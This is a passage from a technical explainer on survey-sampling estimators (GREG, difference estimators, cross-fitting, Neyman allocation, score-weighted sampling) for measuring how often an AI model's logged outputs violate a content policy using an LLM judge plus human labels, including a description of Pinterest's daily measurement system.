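With a single split, the estimate depends on which outputs happen to land in each half. Sanguiao Sande and Zhang therefore average the estimate over all possible splits, which is called Rao-Blackwellisation. The average is still exactly unbiased. If there are too many splits to compute, averaging over a random selection of them also works. They suggest fitting the regression to as much of the sample as possible, up to all but one output, to keep the slope stable. When the sample is a small part of the log, the variance is then close to that of ordinary GREG. With unequal inclusion probabilities, however, the developer may know the chances needed in step 3 only approximately.

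Another correction, the jackknife, estimates the bias by recomputing the result with each unit left out in turn. *A comparison of estimators of mean and its functions in finite populations* (2023) found that it reduced the bias of GREG but raised the variance significantly. A developer with one judge score and a few thousand labels can reasonably use ordinary GREG and accept a bias of a few thousandths of a point. Splitting the sample is much more important when the model is flexible enough to memorise its training data.

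### Training or prompting the judge on the labelled outputs

A developer with 2,000 human labels will probably want to use them to improve the judge. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which the predictive model reproduces every label it was trained on. All the residuals are then zero, so the estimate is just that model's average prediction.

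Suppose a developer fine-tunes a judge until it agrees with all 2,000 labels, but on the rest of the log it catches only half of the violations and raises no false alarms. If H is 1.2%, the judge rate is about 0.6%. The correction is zero because the judge has memorised the sample, so the estimate is also about 0.6%. The standard error is calculated from the residuals, which are all zero, so it is zero too and gives no sign that the estimate is about half of H.

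Prompting can cause a milder form of the same problem. A developer might paste labelled outputs into the prompt as examples, or try 50 prompts and keep the one that agrees best with the labels. Either way, the judge is more accurate on the labelled sample than on the rest of the log, so the correction is too small.

One remedy is to train the judge on some of the labels and correct it with the rest. Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, do this with a language model and choose the split by forecasting how quickly the model improves with more training labels. They fine-tune the model to reduce the variance of its errors rather than the mean squared error. Mean squared error also penalizes a constant error, such as scores that are all 0.1 too high, which the correction removes completely.

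Cross-fitting uses every label both to train a judge and to correct a judge's errors. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) applied it to prediction-powered inference as a less wasteful alternative to a single split. With 2,000 labels in five groups of 400, the developer trains five judges, each on the 1,600 labels outside one group. Each judge scores the log and the 400 labeled outputs it was not trained on, which gives a difference estimate, and the final estimate is the average of the five.

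Each judge is trained without its own 400 test outputs, so its residuals there show how it performs on new outputs. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that the average is exactly unbiased for any training algorithm, provided that the labelled data and the data for the average prediction are independent samples. When the labelled outputs come from the log itself, a slight bias remains because the test outputs cannot include any that the judge was trained on. This bias is negligible with 1,600 training outputs in a million, and the method of Sanguiao Sande and Zhang removes it.

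Cross-fitting requires five judges to score the log instead of one, which may be expensive if each is a large language model. It also protects only against learning that happens separately for each group. An engineer who reads all 2,000 labels while rewriting a prompt carries information from every group into every judge. It is safer to write the prompt using one set of labels and draw a fresh sample for the correction.

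### Wrong inclusion probabilities

All of these methods assume that the sample was drawn as planned. Suppose output i really had a chance πᵢ* of selection, while the developer believes it was πᵢ. Repeating the proof with πᵢ* as the average of Iᵢ gives

bias of Ĥ_diff = (1/N) × the sum, over the log, of (πᵢ*/πᵢ − 1)(hᵢ − sᵢ)

When the inclusion probabilities are wrong, the judge's errors do not cancel out of the estimate. An output contributes to the bias only if its inclusion probability is wrong and the judge disagrees with the labellers about it, so a good judge limits the bias from a bad sampling plan. If the plan is correct, the judge's quality affects only the estimate's precision.

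Suppose a bug halves the chance that each of the log's 12,000 violations is selected for labeling, perhaps because violations occur mostly in long conversations. An estimate from the labels alone would average 0.6% instead of the true 1.2%. If the judge catches 9,500 of the violations, the difference estimator would average 1.075%, because only the 2,500 that the judge misses contribute to its bias.

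Engmark and Opsomer (2025), in *Generalized regression estimation under misspecified sample design*, derive an almost identical expression for GREG. It replaces hᵢ − sᵢ with the residual from the line that would be fitted to a large sample drawn by the flawed procedure. The bias is negligible if these residuals are uncorrelated with the ratio πᵢ*/πᵢ. The causes of flawed sampling they list include faulty sampling frames, out-of-date information about unit sizes, and staff not following the selection procedure.

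They tested the result by drawing 10,000 samples of 99 units from an artificial population of 10,000. They computed the estimates as if the sampling were simple random, but each unit's chance of selection was actually proportional to a variable x₂ that also affected the outcome. A second variable, x₁, was unrelated to selection. The table gives the bias as a percentage of the true total, followed by how often a nominal 95% confidence interval contained that total.

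| Relation between outcome and x₂ | No regression | GREG with x₁ | GREG with x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | +18%, 0% | +18%, 0% | 0%, 94% |
| Line with a bump | +18%, 0% | +18%, 0% | +1%, 91% |
| Quadratic curve | +35%, 8% | +35%, 8% | −15%, 49% |

Regression on x₁ did not reduce the bias. Regression on x₂ removed it when a straight line fitted well, but only reduced it when the relation was curved. For a safety team, a judge score therefore helps if it accounts for whatever distorted the sampling, while an unrelated predictor does not. The standard errors did not reveal the bias because they accurately measured how much the estimates varied around the wrong value.

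Engmark and Opsomer also propose a warning sign that uses groups of known size, such as languages. The developer compares each group's weighted size in the sample with its size in the log, and combines the discrepancies with the residuals. This measure recovered 99% of the bias of GREG with x₁ when selection chances were wrong by the same factor throughout each group, and between 50% and 76% when the errors also varied within groups. A large value is a reason to add the group to the regression, but a small one does not prove that the sampling was sound.

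### Outputs that nobody can review and labels that are missing

Some outputs may be readable only by the judge, not by human labellers. The correction for these outputs comes from the rest of the log, so it is right only if the judge's average error is the same on both groups. Suppose the judge overstates the rate by 1.58 percentage points on the outputs that labellers can read, but understates it by 1 point on the 5% that they cannot. The correction then subtracts 1.58 points from the rate for that 5% when it should add 1, so the overall estimate is too low by 5% of 2.58, or 0.13 points.

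Some selected outputs may also go unlabelled because labellers skip those that are long, distressing, too ambiguous to decide or in a language they read poorly. Suppose they skip 60 of 2,000 outputs and find 12 violations among the other 1,940. If experts would have found 12 more among the skipped outputs, the violation rate in the full sample is 1.2%, but dropping the skipped outputs gives 0.62%. The judge corrects this only if its average error is the same on skipped outputs as on the others, which is unlikely if outputs that are hard for people to judge are also hard for language models.

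Hasler and Eustache (2022), in *Quasi-model assisted estimators under nonresponse in sample surveys*, treat missing responses, which here are missing labels, as a second stage of sampling with unknown probabilities. They estimate each unit's chance of having a response from known characteristics. Here, these could be the judge's score, the language and the length of the reply. Dividing each residual by that estimated chance as well as by πᵢ gives more weight to labeled outputs that resemble the skipped ones. The bias is negligible if either the model of the labels or the model of which labels are missing is right.

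This double protection still requires that, among outputs with the same characteristics, skipping is unrelated to whether the output violates the policy. This is implausible when labellers skip outputs because they are borderline. A better remedy is to send the skipped outputs to senior reviewers. If 60 are too many, the reviewers can label a random 20 and count each three times, which restores known inclusion probabilities. At a minimum, the developer can report the range of possible rates in the sample, which is 0.6% to 3.6% with 12 known violations and 60 missing labels.

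### A judge that changes between the sample and the log

The proof requires each sampled output to have the same judge score in both parts of the formula. Mozer points out that companies often update language models without notice, so the labelled outputs may have scores from the old version and the log from the new one. The difference estimator is then off by the new version's flag rate on the log minus the old version's. If the old version would flag 2.78% of the log and the new version flags 2.2%, the estimate is too low by 0.58 percentage points, nearly half of a human-label rate of 1.2%. With a slope of 0.32, GREG is too low by about 0.19 points. Collecting more labels does not reduce either error.

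Developers can avoid the problem by scoring the whole log once and looking up the sampled outputs' scores in that file. The estimate then stays unbiased even if the judge changes halfway through the log, because each output still has a single fixed score. If the old scores are lost, running the current version on 2,000 labelled outputs again costs little. Random variation in a judge's answers is less serious, because scoring the sample a second time with the same version and prompt adds noise but gives the same scores on average.

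### Comparing two models or two months

Developers often care more about whether a new model has a lower rate than about the rate itself. Mozer shows that pooling the labels from both models and calculating a single correction can bias this comparison. Mozer's example is an experiment in which a machine scores essays by two groups of students, but the same derivation applies to two models.

Let δ_A and δ_B be the mean residuals, human label minus judge score, over the logs of models A and B. The judge rates are then H_A − δ_A and H_B − δ_B. A pooled correction adds the same number to both, so it cancels when the developer subtracts one estimate from the other:

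estimated change = (H_B − δ_B) − (H_A − δ_A) = (H_B − H_A) + (δ_A − δ_B)

The bias, δ_A − δ_B, is the difference between the judge's average errors on the two models. Adding labels does not reduce it, because the calculation no longer includes them.

Suppose both models have a human-label rate of 1.2%. The judge flags 2.78% of the old model's outputs but only 2% of the new model's, because the new model writes in a style that triggers fewer false alarms. With a pooled correction, the violation rate seems to fall by 0.78 percentage points, although the human-label rate is unchanged. The result also looks very precise, because the judge has scored every output in both logs, so the two judge rates have no sampling error.

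Mozer says that using the judge's predictions without correction gives an even larger bias than a pooled correction, but the formula in the same paper implies the opposite. If the developer uses human labels where they exist and the judge's predictions elsewhere, the bias is slightly smaller because the labelled outputs are counted correctly.

Correcting each model's estimate with human labels of its own outputs fixes this. The old model's estimate is 2.78% − 1.58% = 1.2% and the new model's is 2% − 0.8% = 1.2%, so the estimated change is zero on average. In GREG, the two models can share a slope as long as each has its own intercept.

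The same applies to trends over time, so each month needs its own labels. If a team labels a sample in January and uses that correction all year, its monthly chart shows changes in the judge rate, which can come from the model's behaviour or from the judge's errors.

Correcting each model's estimate separately makes the comparison less precise, because both corrections have sampling error. If the judge and the labellers disagree on about 2% of outputs, a comparison using the difference estimator with 1,000 labels per model has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so it could easily miss a fall in the rate of harmful outputs from 1.2% to 0.6%.

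## How many human labels does a judge save?

In a large log, GREG cuts the number of human labels needed for a given precision by a share equal to the squared correlation between judge scores and human labels. A correlation of 0.8 saves 64% of the labels, and one of 0.3 saves 9%. The correlation tends to be low when violations are rare, so a judge that does well on a test set can save very few labels on a production log.

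### The variance under simple random sampling

The mean judge score over the log has no sampling error, so all the error in the difference estimator comes from the mean residual in the labelled sample. The variance of a sample mean is the variance of the individual values divided by their number. For a simple random sample of n outputs,

variance of Ĥ_diff ≈ Var(h − s) / n

where Var(h − s) is the variance of the residuals over the whole log. The exact formula has an extra factor of 1 − n/N, because a sample that covers much of the log leaves less to chance. With 2,000 labels from a million outputs this factor is 0.998, and it is the same for labels alone, the difference estimator and GREG.

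GREG multiplies the score by a slope b. For any fixed b, the variance of the residuals is

Var(h − b × s) = Var(h) − 2b × Cov(h, s) + b² × Var(s)

Plotted against b, this is a U-shaped parabola. At b = 0 it gives the variance for labels alone, and at b = 1 the variance for the difference estimator. Its lowest point is at b = Cov(h, s)/Var(s), which is the least-squares slope that GREG estimates. Substituting that slope gives

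variance of Ĥ_GREG ≈ Var(h) × (1 − ρ²) / n

where ρ is the correlation between label and score over the log. For yes/no labels, Var(h) equals H(1 − H).

Adding a constant to every score, or doubling every score, leaves ρ unchanged, so consistent exaggeration by the judge doesn't reduce the number of labels GREG saves. A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how many labels it saves. If 1% of outputs violate the policy, a judge that never flags anything agrees with the labellers 99% of the time, but it saves no labels because its scores never vary.

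### From variance to labels

Since GREG multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², n labels with a judge are worth n/(1 − ρ²) labels without one. The gain is smaller if the log is not much larger than the labelled sample. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the effective number of labels as

n_eff = n / [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)]

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works in the other direction, from the precision a study needs to the number of human reviews. If n* labels would be enough without a judge, solving Kim's variance equation for n gives

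n = n* × (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² × n*/N)

In Kim's example, an investigator wants the precision of 200 human reviews and has a judge whose squared correlation with the human labels is 0.7. With 2,000 judged outputs, 65 human reviews are enough. Judging more outputs helps less and less, because the number of human reviews needed never falls below 200 × 0.3 = 60.

Before collecting the labels, the investigator has to guess ρ², usually from a pilot study. If the true value in this example were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the 65 reviews would be worth about 126 labels, short of the 200 the study needed.

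Arawjo checked the formula by simulating statistical tests on data with 1,000 judged items. At a squared correlation of 0.4, the tests performed on average as if they had 1.57 times as many human labels, and at 0.6 about 2.3 times as many. At 0.2, the gain was only 6% in the worst case, although the formula predicts up to 25%. Arawjo therefore recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. These thresholds are sensible for small studies, but a team that labels thousands of outputs and already runs the judge might reasonably want a 15% saving.

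### Why the saving shrinks when violations are rare

For a yes/no judge, the squared correlation depends on the judge's recall r, its false-positive rate f and the human-label rate H. Both r and f here treat the human labels as correct. The judge flags a share J = rH + f(1 − H) of the log, and the covariance of flag and label is H(1 − H)(r − f). Therefore

ρ² = H(1 − H)(r − f)² / [J(1 − J)]

The table applies this to a judge with 80% recall and a very large log.

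| Human-label rate | False-positive rate | Share of flags that are right | ρ² | What 2,000 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 82% | 0.62 | 5,300 |
| 1% | 2% | 29% | 0.22 | 2,600 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 4% | 0.03 | 2,100 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 44% | 0.36 | 3,100 |

The judge is equally good at telling violations from harmless outputs in all of the first three rows, but its false alarms outnumber its correct flags when violations are rare. When H is small, ρ² is roughly the recall multiplied by the share of flags that are correct. At 1% prevalence, this gives 0.8 × 0.29 ≈ 0.23, close to the exact value of 0.22.

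This approximation suggests that, when violations are rare, reducing a judge's false positives can help more than raising its recall. At 0.1% prevalence, raising recall from 80% to 100% while leaving the false-positive rate at 2% would increase ρ² only from 0.03 to 0.05. Keeping recall at 80% and cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would increase ρ² to 0.36.

It also explains why results on a balanced test set are misleading. If half of the test outputs are violations, a judge with 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate has a squared correlation of 0.63. A developer who used this figure to plan a study of a log with 1% violations would overestimate the number of labels saved by a factor of nearly three.

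### When a judge makes the estimate worse

With 1% prevalence, 2,000 labels and the same judge, the standard errors are:

- labels alone: 0.22 percentage points
- GREG: 0.20 points
- difference estimator: 0.33 points

The judge's false alarms, which cover almost 2% of the log, again make the difference estimator less precise. With it, the 2,000 labels give only as precise an estimate as about 920 labels would without a judge, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge than to use its raw flags.

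Song and colleagues show that using the unscaled judge is worse than using labels alone whenever Var(s) is more than twice Cov(h, s), that is, whenever the best slope is below one half. This is because the parabola is symmetrical around the best slope, so if that slope is below one half, b = 1 is further from the lowest point than b = 0. For a yes/no judge and rare violations, the best slope is close to the share of flags that are right, so the difference estimator helps only if more than about half of the flags are right. Even the judge in the last row of the table falls just short, with 44% of its flags right.

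### Graded scores

A yes/no flag doesn't distinguish borderline outputs from obvious violations. Suppose that, at 1% prevalence, the judge flags the same 27,800 of a million logged outputs as before, but now divides them into clear and possible violations.

| Score | Outputs in log | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (clear violation) | 7,000 | 6,000 | 85.7% |
| 0.5 (possible violation) | 20,800 | 2,000 | 9.6% |
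| 0 (no violation) | 972,200 | 2,000 | 0.2% |

The developer can use these scores in several ways, with different results.

| Use of the score | ρ² | Standard error with 2,000 labels (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Flag clear and possible violations | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Flag clear violations only | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Fit a straight line to the scores 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Predict the violation rate at each score | 0.53 | 0.15 |

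The last method works best because it uses the expected label given the score, which is the share of outputs with that score that labellers would mark as violating. Call this share μ(s). For any other prediction g(s), the variance of the residuals is

Var(h − g(s)) = the average variance of h among outputs with the same score + Var(μ(s) − g(s))

No prediction based on the score can reduce the first term, because it comes from differences between outputs that the judge scores identically. The second term is zero if g(s) equals μ(s) or differs from it only by a constant. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* reaches the same conclusion from the general theory of efficient estimators. With a yes/no judge, GREG already predicts the violation rate in each group, so its predictions can be improved only when the judge gives graded scores.

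In this example, a stricter threshold alone gives most of the gain over the original flags. The straight line does worse than that threshold because the violation rate at a score of 0.5 is only about a ninth of the rate at a score of 1. A developer who does not know the right threshold in advance can use score bands or a curve instead.

*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) tested such refinements on judges of summaries and answers to questions. It found that estimates based on score bands were especially useful when there were a few hundred labels and the judge's scores had a non-linear relation to human ratings.

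### What studies have measured

Early attempts saved few labels. In 2018, a method that was essentially GREG cut the cost of evaluating summaries and answers to questions by only 7–13%. The automatic metrics of the time correlated poorly with human judgements. BLEU, for example, counts the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text.

Language-model judges were better, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's errors can save more than half of the labels. They found even smaller savings in their experiments.

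This limit matters most when a developer tests its best model on hard questions and has no stronger model to check the answers. It matters less for a safety team, because recognising a violation in a finished reply can be easier than answering a hard question, and the team can use a stronger model as the judge than the one that wrote the reply. A judge with a squared correlation of 0.62, as in the first row of the earlier table, would save more than half the labels.

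Later studies have measured savings in particular applications. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimated the share of relevant products among the first four results of a shopping search. With 30 human-labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding judgements by Claude 3 Sonnet on 60,000 queries cost $946 and reduced the standard error to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries would give without a judge. Using Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, cost $79 and reduced it to 3.86, equivalent to about 40 human-labelled queries.

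Most of that spending was unnecessary, since Divekar found that 3,000 judged queries gave nearly the same standard error as 60,000, as the formula for n_eff predicts. With 100 judged outputs for every label, scoring more can recover at most 1% of ρ². So a developer with 2,000 labels could score a random sample of 200,000 outputs instead of the whole log and lose very little precision.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, found much smaller savings when language models predicted how individual people would answer survey questions. In one dataset, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted answers to 133 questions from a large US political survey. In the other, GPT-4o predicted answers to 68 questions from behavioural economics. For each question, Ye and Yoganarasimhan treated all the human answers as the population, repeatedly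 drew small samples from it, and compared the resulting estimates with the average of all the answers.

For 40 of the 133 political questions and 26 of the 68 economics questions, the best slope was zero, so the predictions saved no human answers. Because the slope was restricted to between 0 and 1, a zero can also mean that the predictions tended to go in the wrong direction. With the same number of human answers for every question, PPI++ reduced the mean squared error by only 1.5% in the political survey and 3.6% in the economics data. Using the predictions without a slope raised the average variance in the economics data from 0.110 to 0.123.

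On questions about anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number influences people's estimates, GPT-4o's predictions were 79% accurate, the fourth highest accuracy among 14 types of task. The average best slope was still only 0.01, because the model was roughly right about the average person but could not predict who would answer high or low.

A safety judge has an easier task than a model predicting a stranger's opinion, because it reads the same text as the labeller. The survey results therefore probably understate the savings for policy violations. But they show that savings can vary greatly between questions given to the same model, so large savings on weapons instructions are weak evidence of large savings on self-harm.

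Ye and Yoganarasimhan reduced error further by shifting human answers to the questions where the predictions helped least. If all questions matter equally and every answer costs the same, the best number of answers for each question is proportional to the square root of its residual variance. By predicting that variance from each question's wording, they raised the total reduction in mean squared error to 10.5% and 11.4%. A developer measuring several policies could divide a labelling budget the same way, and a similar rule applies to dividing labels between parts of one log.

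### The cost of estimating the slope

The variance formula for GREG treats the slope as known, but the developer has to estimate it from the labels, and errors in the slope add noise. The *PPI++* paper states that its method always improves on labels alone. Mani and colleagues show that this is true only in the limit of many labels. If labels and scores follow a normal distribution and the log is very large, the variance relative to labels alone is

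[n − (n − 2)ρ²] / (n − 1)

Estimating the slope from 20 labels raises the variance by about 5% if the judge's scores are uncorrelated with the labels. With n labels, the judge helps only if its correlation with them exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.02 for 2,000.

When violations are rare, the data are far from normally distributed, and many more labels are needed before the judge helps. At 0.1% prevalence, the judge with 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate has a correlation of 0.17, so 36 labels would be enough to benefit under the rule for normal data. But a sample of 2,000 outputs contains only about 42 flagged ones, of which one or two are violations, so the estimated slope could easily be zero or twice the right value.

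By the usual variance formula for post-stratification, these errors add about 2% to the variance with 2,000 labels, which reduces the saving from 3% to about 1%. With fewer than about 1,300 labels, GREG would be less precise than the labels alone. At 1% prevalence, the same judge's saving falls only from 22% to 21%.

In *Regression for the Mean*, Eyre and Madras (2024) observed this problem when estimating how often language models refuse a request. They had human labels for more than 50,000 replies from several models, and repeatedly drew a small labelled sample and 1,000 other replies with automated predictions. PPI++ had up to 20% more error than the labels alone for one model, and about 30% less for another. The predictions for the first model varied half as much as those for the second. They suspect that this low variance caused the extra error, because the slope formula divides by the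 variance of the predictions and so magnifies any error in the covariance. A judge that rarely flags anything also produces predictions with low variance, so the same problem could arise there.

They tried ridge regression, which pulls the slope toward zero by adding a positive constant to that denominator. They also fitted an S-shaped curve, with a similar penalty on large coefficients. Both methods had about 10% less error than labels alone for the model on which PPI++ failed. The advantage was greatest at around 20 labels. With larger samples, ridge regression gave nearly the same results as PPI++.

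Taking the slope from last month's labels removes GREG's bias and also avoids this loss. The slope does not have to be very accurate. Because the parabola is symmetrical around the best value, any fixed slope between zero and twice that value gives a more precise estimate than labels alone, and a slope of half the best value gives three quarters of the possible saving.

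## How should the sample be drawn when violations are rare?

When violations are rare, labellers should review a larger share of the outputs that the judge flags than of the rest. Most of the labels should still go to unflagged outputs, because there are so many of them that violations the judge missed cause most of the uncertainty.

Suppose a log of 1,000,000 outputs contains 500 that labellers would mark as violating, a rate of 50 per 100,000. The judge flags 400 of these and 5,000 harmless outputs.

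| | Violating | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 5,000 | 5,400 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 994,500 | 994,600 |

A simple random sample of 2,000 outputs contains one violation on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. The standard error is 50 per 100,000, as large as the violation rate. GREG barely reduces this error, because the squared correlation between flags and labels is only 0.06. The judge is more useful for choosing which outputs people label.

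### Splitting the labels between flagged and unflagged outputs

In stratified sampling, the developer divides the log into groups, or strata, before the draw and takes a random sample from each. As in post-stratification, the estimate weights each stratum's violation rate by its share of the log. Equivalently, each labelled output is weighted by its stratum's size divided by the number of labels there. With 1,000 labels in each stratum, a labelled output represents 5.4 outputs if it was flagged and 994.6 if it was not. Each weight is the inverse of the output's probability of being sampled, so the estimate is design-unbiased.

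The flagged sample contains about 74 violations. It adds 40 per 100,000 to the estimated rate, with a standard error of about 4, so the developer can estimate this part of the rate quite precisely.

The unflagged sample is much less informative. It contains no violations about 90% of the time, and a single violation adds about 100 per 100,000 to the estimate. The developer therefore usually gets an estimate near 40 and occasionally one near 140. The estimates average 50, but few are close to it.

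If 1,000 labeled unflagged outputs contain no violations, the violation rate among unflagged outputs could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 1,000 labels would all be clean 5% of the time. The judge could therefore be missing about 300 violations per 100,000 outputs, six times the true rate for the whole log. This bound follows from the rule of three, by which n clean labels give an upper bound of about 3/n. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites the rule's use in emergency medicine, where a complication that nobody has yet seen may still occur.

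To bound the judge's misses at 10 per 100,000, labellers would have to check about 30,000 unflagged outputs and find no violations. With this judge, they would probably find some, because 30,000 unflagged outputs would contain about three violations on average. If they found exactly three, the upper bound would be about 26 per 100,000.

### Neyman allocation

The even split is simple, but it isn't the most precise. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, use the standard variance formula for a stratified estimate:

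variance of Ĥ = the sum, over strata, of (N_g/N)² × (1 − n_g/N_g) × S_g²/n_g

Here N_g is the size of stratum g, n_g is its number of labels and S_g is the standard deviation of those labels. Ignoring the small correction for sampling a large part of a stratum, the variance is lowest when n_g is proportional to N_g × S_g. This rule is called Neyman allocation. Ye and Yoganarasimhan's square-root rule for dividing labels between survey questions has the same origin.

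For yes/no labels, S_g = √(p_g(1 − p_g)), where p_g is the violation rate in group g. S_g is about 0.26 for flagged outputs and 0.01 for unflagged ones. Multiplying by group size gives 5,400 × 0.26 ≈ 1,400 and 994,600 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000, so Neyman allocation assigns 248 labels to flagged outputs and 1,752 to unflagged ones. The standard error is 25 per 100,000, compared with 32 for the even split. A simple random sample would require nearly 8,000 labels to be as precise.

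The unflagged stratum gets seven of every eight labels, even though a flagged output is over 700 times as likely to violate the policy as an unflagged one. This happens because the allocation scales with a stratum's size but only with the square root of its violation rate.

The developer does not know these rates in advance. Choi and colleagues estimate them with a pilot sample of ten outputs per stratum, then use the results to allocate the remaining labels. Pooling all the labels at the end could bias the estimate, because the pilot results affected how many more outputs people labelled. They instead count the pilot outputs individually and use the second sample to represent only the rest of the stratum:

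estimated rate in stratum = [violations in pilot + (N_g − pilot size) × rate in second sample] / N_g

Such a small pilot would work poorly here. To avoid a standard deviation of zero, the method adds half a violation to the pilot count and one to the pilot size. With no violations among ten unflagged outputs, the estimated rate would be 0.5/11, or 4.5%, about 450 times the true rate. If the pilot also found one violation among ten flagged outputs, only about 18 of the remaining 1,980 labels would go to flagged outputs. It would probably be better to allocate the labels using last month's rates.

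The best allocation also depends on the data. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test, stratified by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every stratum got the same number of labels, 2.46 when labels were proportional to stratum size, and 2.41 with Neyman allocation. The even split did badly because it used many labels on confidence levels that the model rarely reported. In the rare-violation log, an even split does better than proportional allocation because the small flagged stratum contains most of the violations.

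If the judge gives finer scores, the developer can also stratify the unflagged outputs by score. Suppose 80 of the 100 missed violations fall in a borderline band of 50,000 outputs. Neyman allocation over the three strata would reduce the standard error from 25 to about 17 per 100,000. This works only if the missed violations tend to have higher scores than other unflagged outputs.

### Sampling in proportion to a score

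A developer can also give every output its own chance of selection. Suppose each of m draws selects output i with probability pᵢ, which is proportional to the output's score, and the same output can come up more than once. The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator, published in 1943, is

Ĥ = (1/N) × the sum, over the m draws, of hᵢ/(m × pᵢ)

The estimator is design-unbiased whatever the score, for the same reason as the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, provided that every output has a nonzero chance of selection. If outputs are drawn without replacement, the weight is 1/πᵢ, where πᵢ is the probability that output i is included in the sample.

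The minimum chance also must not be too small. Suppose the developer gives flagged outputs a score of 1 and unflagged ones a score of 0, then adds 0.000001 to every score. Most samples of 2,000 would contain no unflagged outputs, so the estimate would almost always be about 40 per 100,000. About once in 27,000 samples, the sample would include a violation that the judge missed. That output would represent 2.7 million outputs, more than the whole log, and the estimated violation rate would be about 270%. The average over all possible samples would still be exactly 50 per 100,000, but this would not help a developer who draws only one sample.

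In the rare-violation log, Neyman allocation gives each unflagged output about 1/26 of a flagged output's chance of being sampled. Another safeguard is to reserve some labels for sampling based only on stratum size. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) audits labels in 300 strata and allocates 40% of the selection probability by size alone, so that every nonempty stratum can be sampled regardless of earlier labels.

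### Pinterest's system

Pinterest has used score-based sampling every day for more than a year to estimate the share of views that go to violating content. Dobi and colleagues give each item the sampling weight

wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν × (sⱼ^γ + ε)

Cⱼ is the item's number of views that day, sⱼ is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, and ε is the small constant that keeps every item's chance of selection above zero. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and Pinterest sets both to 1. Items without a risk score can get the day's median score. In a log of private chats, where each reply has one reader, only the risk score and the constant would matter.

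To draw the sample, the system generates a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item, calculates −log(U)/wⱼ, and keeps the items with the smallest results. This takes a single pass through the data. With pⱼ as the item's weight divided by the sum of all weights, the estimate is

estimated share of views = [the sum of Cⱼhⱼ/pⱼ over the sample] ÷ [the sum of Cⱼ/pⱼ over the sample]

The scores affect only which items the system selects, so a worse risk model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The same sample also provides separate estimates by country, content age or part of the site.

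In three policy areas, the share of violating items in the sample was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as high as when Pinterest sampled by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system can typically detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5% of the mean rate.

Finding more violations does not always make the estimate more precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items with a violation rate of about 0.5%, drew samples of 10,000, and varied the exponent on the risk score.

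| Exponent γ | Violating share of sample | Effective share of sample | Interval width (γ = 1 is 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 100% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 43% | 1.0 |
| 2 | – | 8% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 20% | 1% | 2.9 |

The effective share measures how unequal the weights are. An effective share of 8% means the weights are as uneven as if 800 of the 10,000 items counted equally and the rest did not count. The interval can still narrow when most of the large weights belong to low-scoring items that are rarely violations, as happens at γ = 2.

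When the exponent on the risk score is γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items are violations, but the interval is about one and a half times as wide as it would be if sampling ignored the score. An item with a score of 0.3 is 1/81 as likely to be drawn as an item with a score of 0.9 and the same number of views, compared with 1/3 as likely at γ = 1. If a low-scoring violation enters the sample, its large weight can dominate the estimate. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest exponent that produces enough violations.

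In a simulation where the risk model became less accurate over time, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, but the interval widened by 27% with moderate deterioration and 63% with severe deterioration. The effective share barely changed, so a team also needs to monitor the number of violations in its sample.

Pinterest labels its samples with a language model that can also read images. The model processes about 100 times as many items as human reviewers, at about 5% of the cost per label. Before using the model for a policy, Pinterest compares the model's measurements with majority votes of three human reviewers and tests it on examples labelled by policy experts. People then check a random part of each day's sample.

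Pinterest also compared language models with a single trained reviewer on two policies, using F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The majority vote of three language-model calls scored 1.8 and 0.6 points lower than the reviewer, while the majority vote of three people scored 3.4 and 2.7 points higher. Individual models varied more, with recall on one policy ranging from 14 points below the reviewer's to 4 points above.

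Pinterest estimates the violation rate from its language model's labels, not from human labels. In many policy areas, inconsistent labelling and changes in the mix of content cause more of the daily variation than sampling error does, so a larger sample would not help much. When the rate changes enough to trigger an alert, the system relabels the same items and experts review the violations that affect the estimate most.

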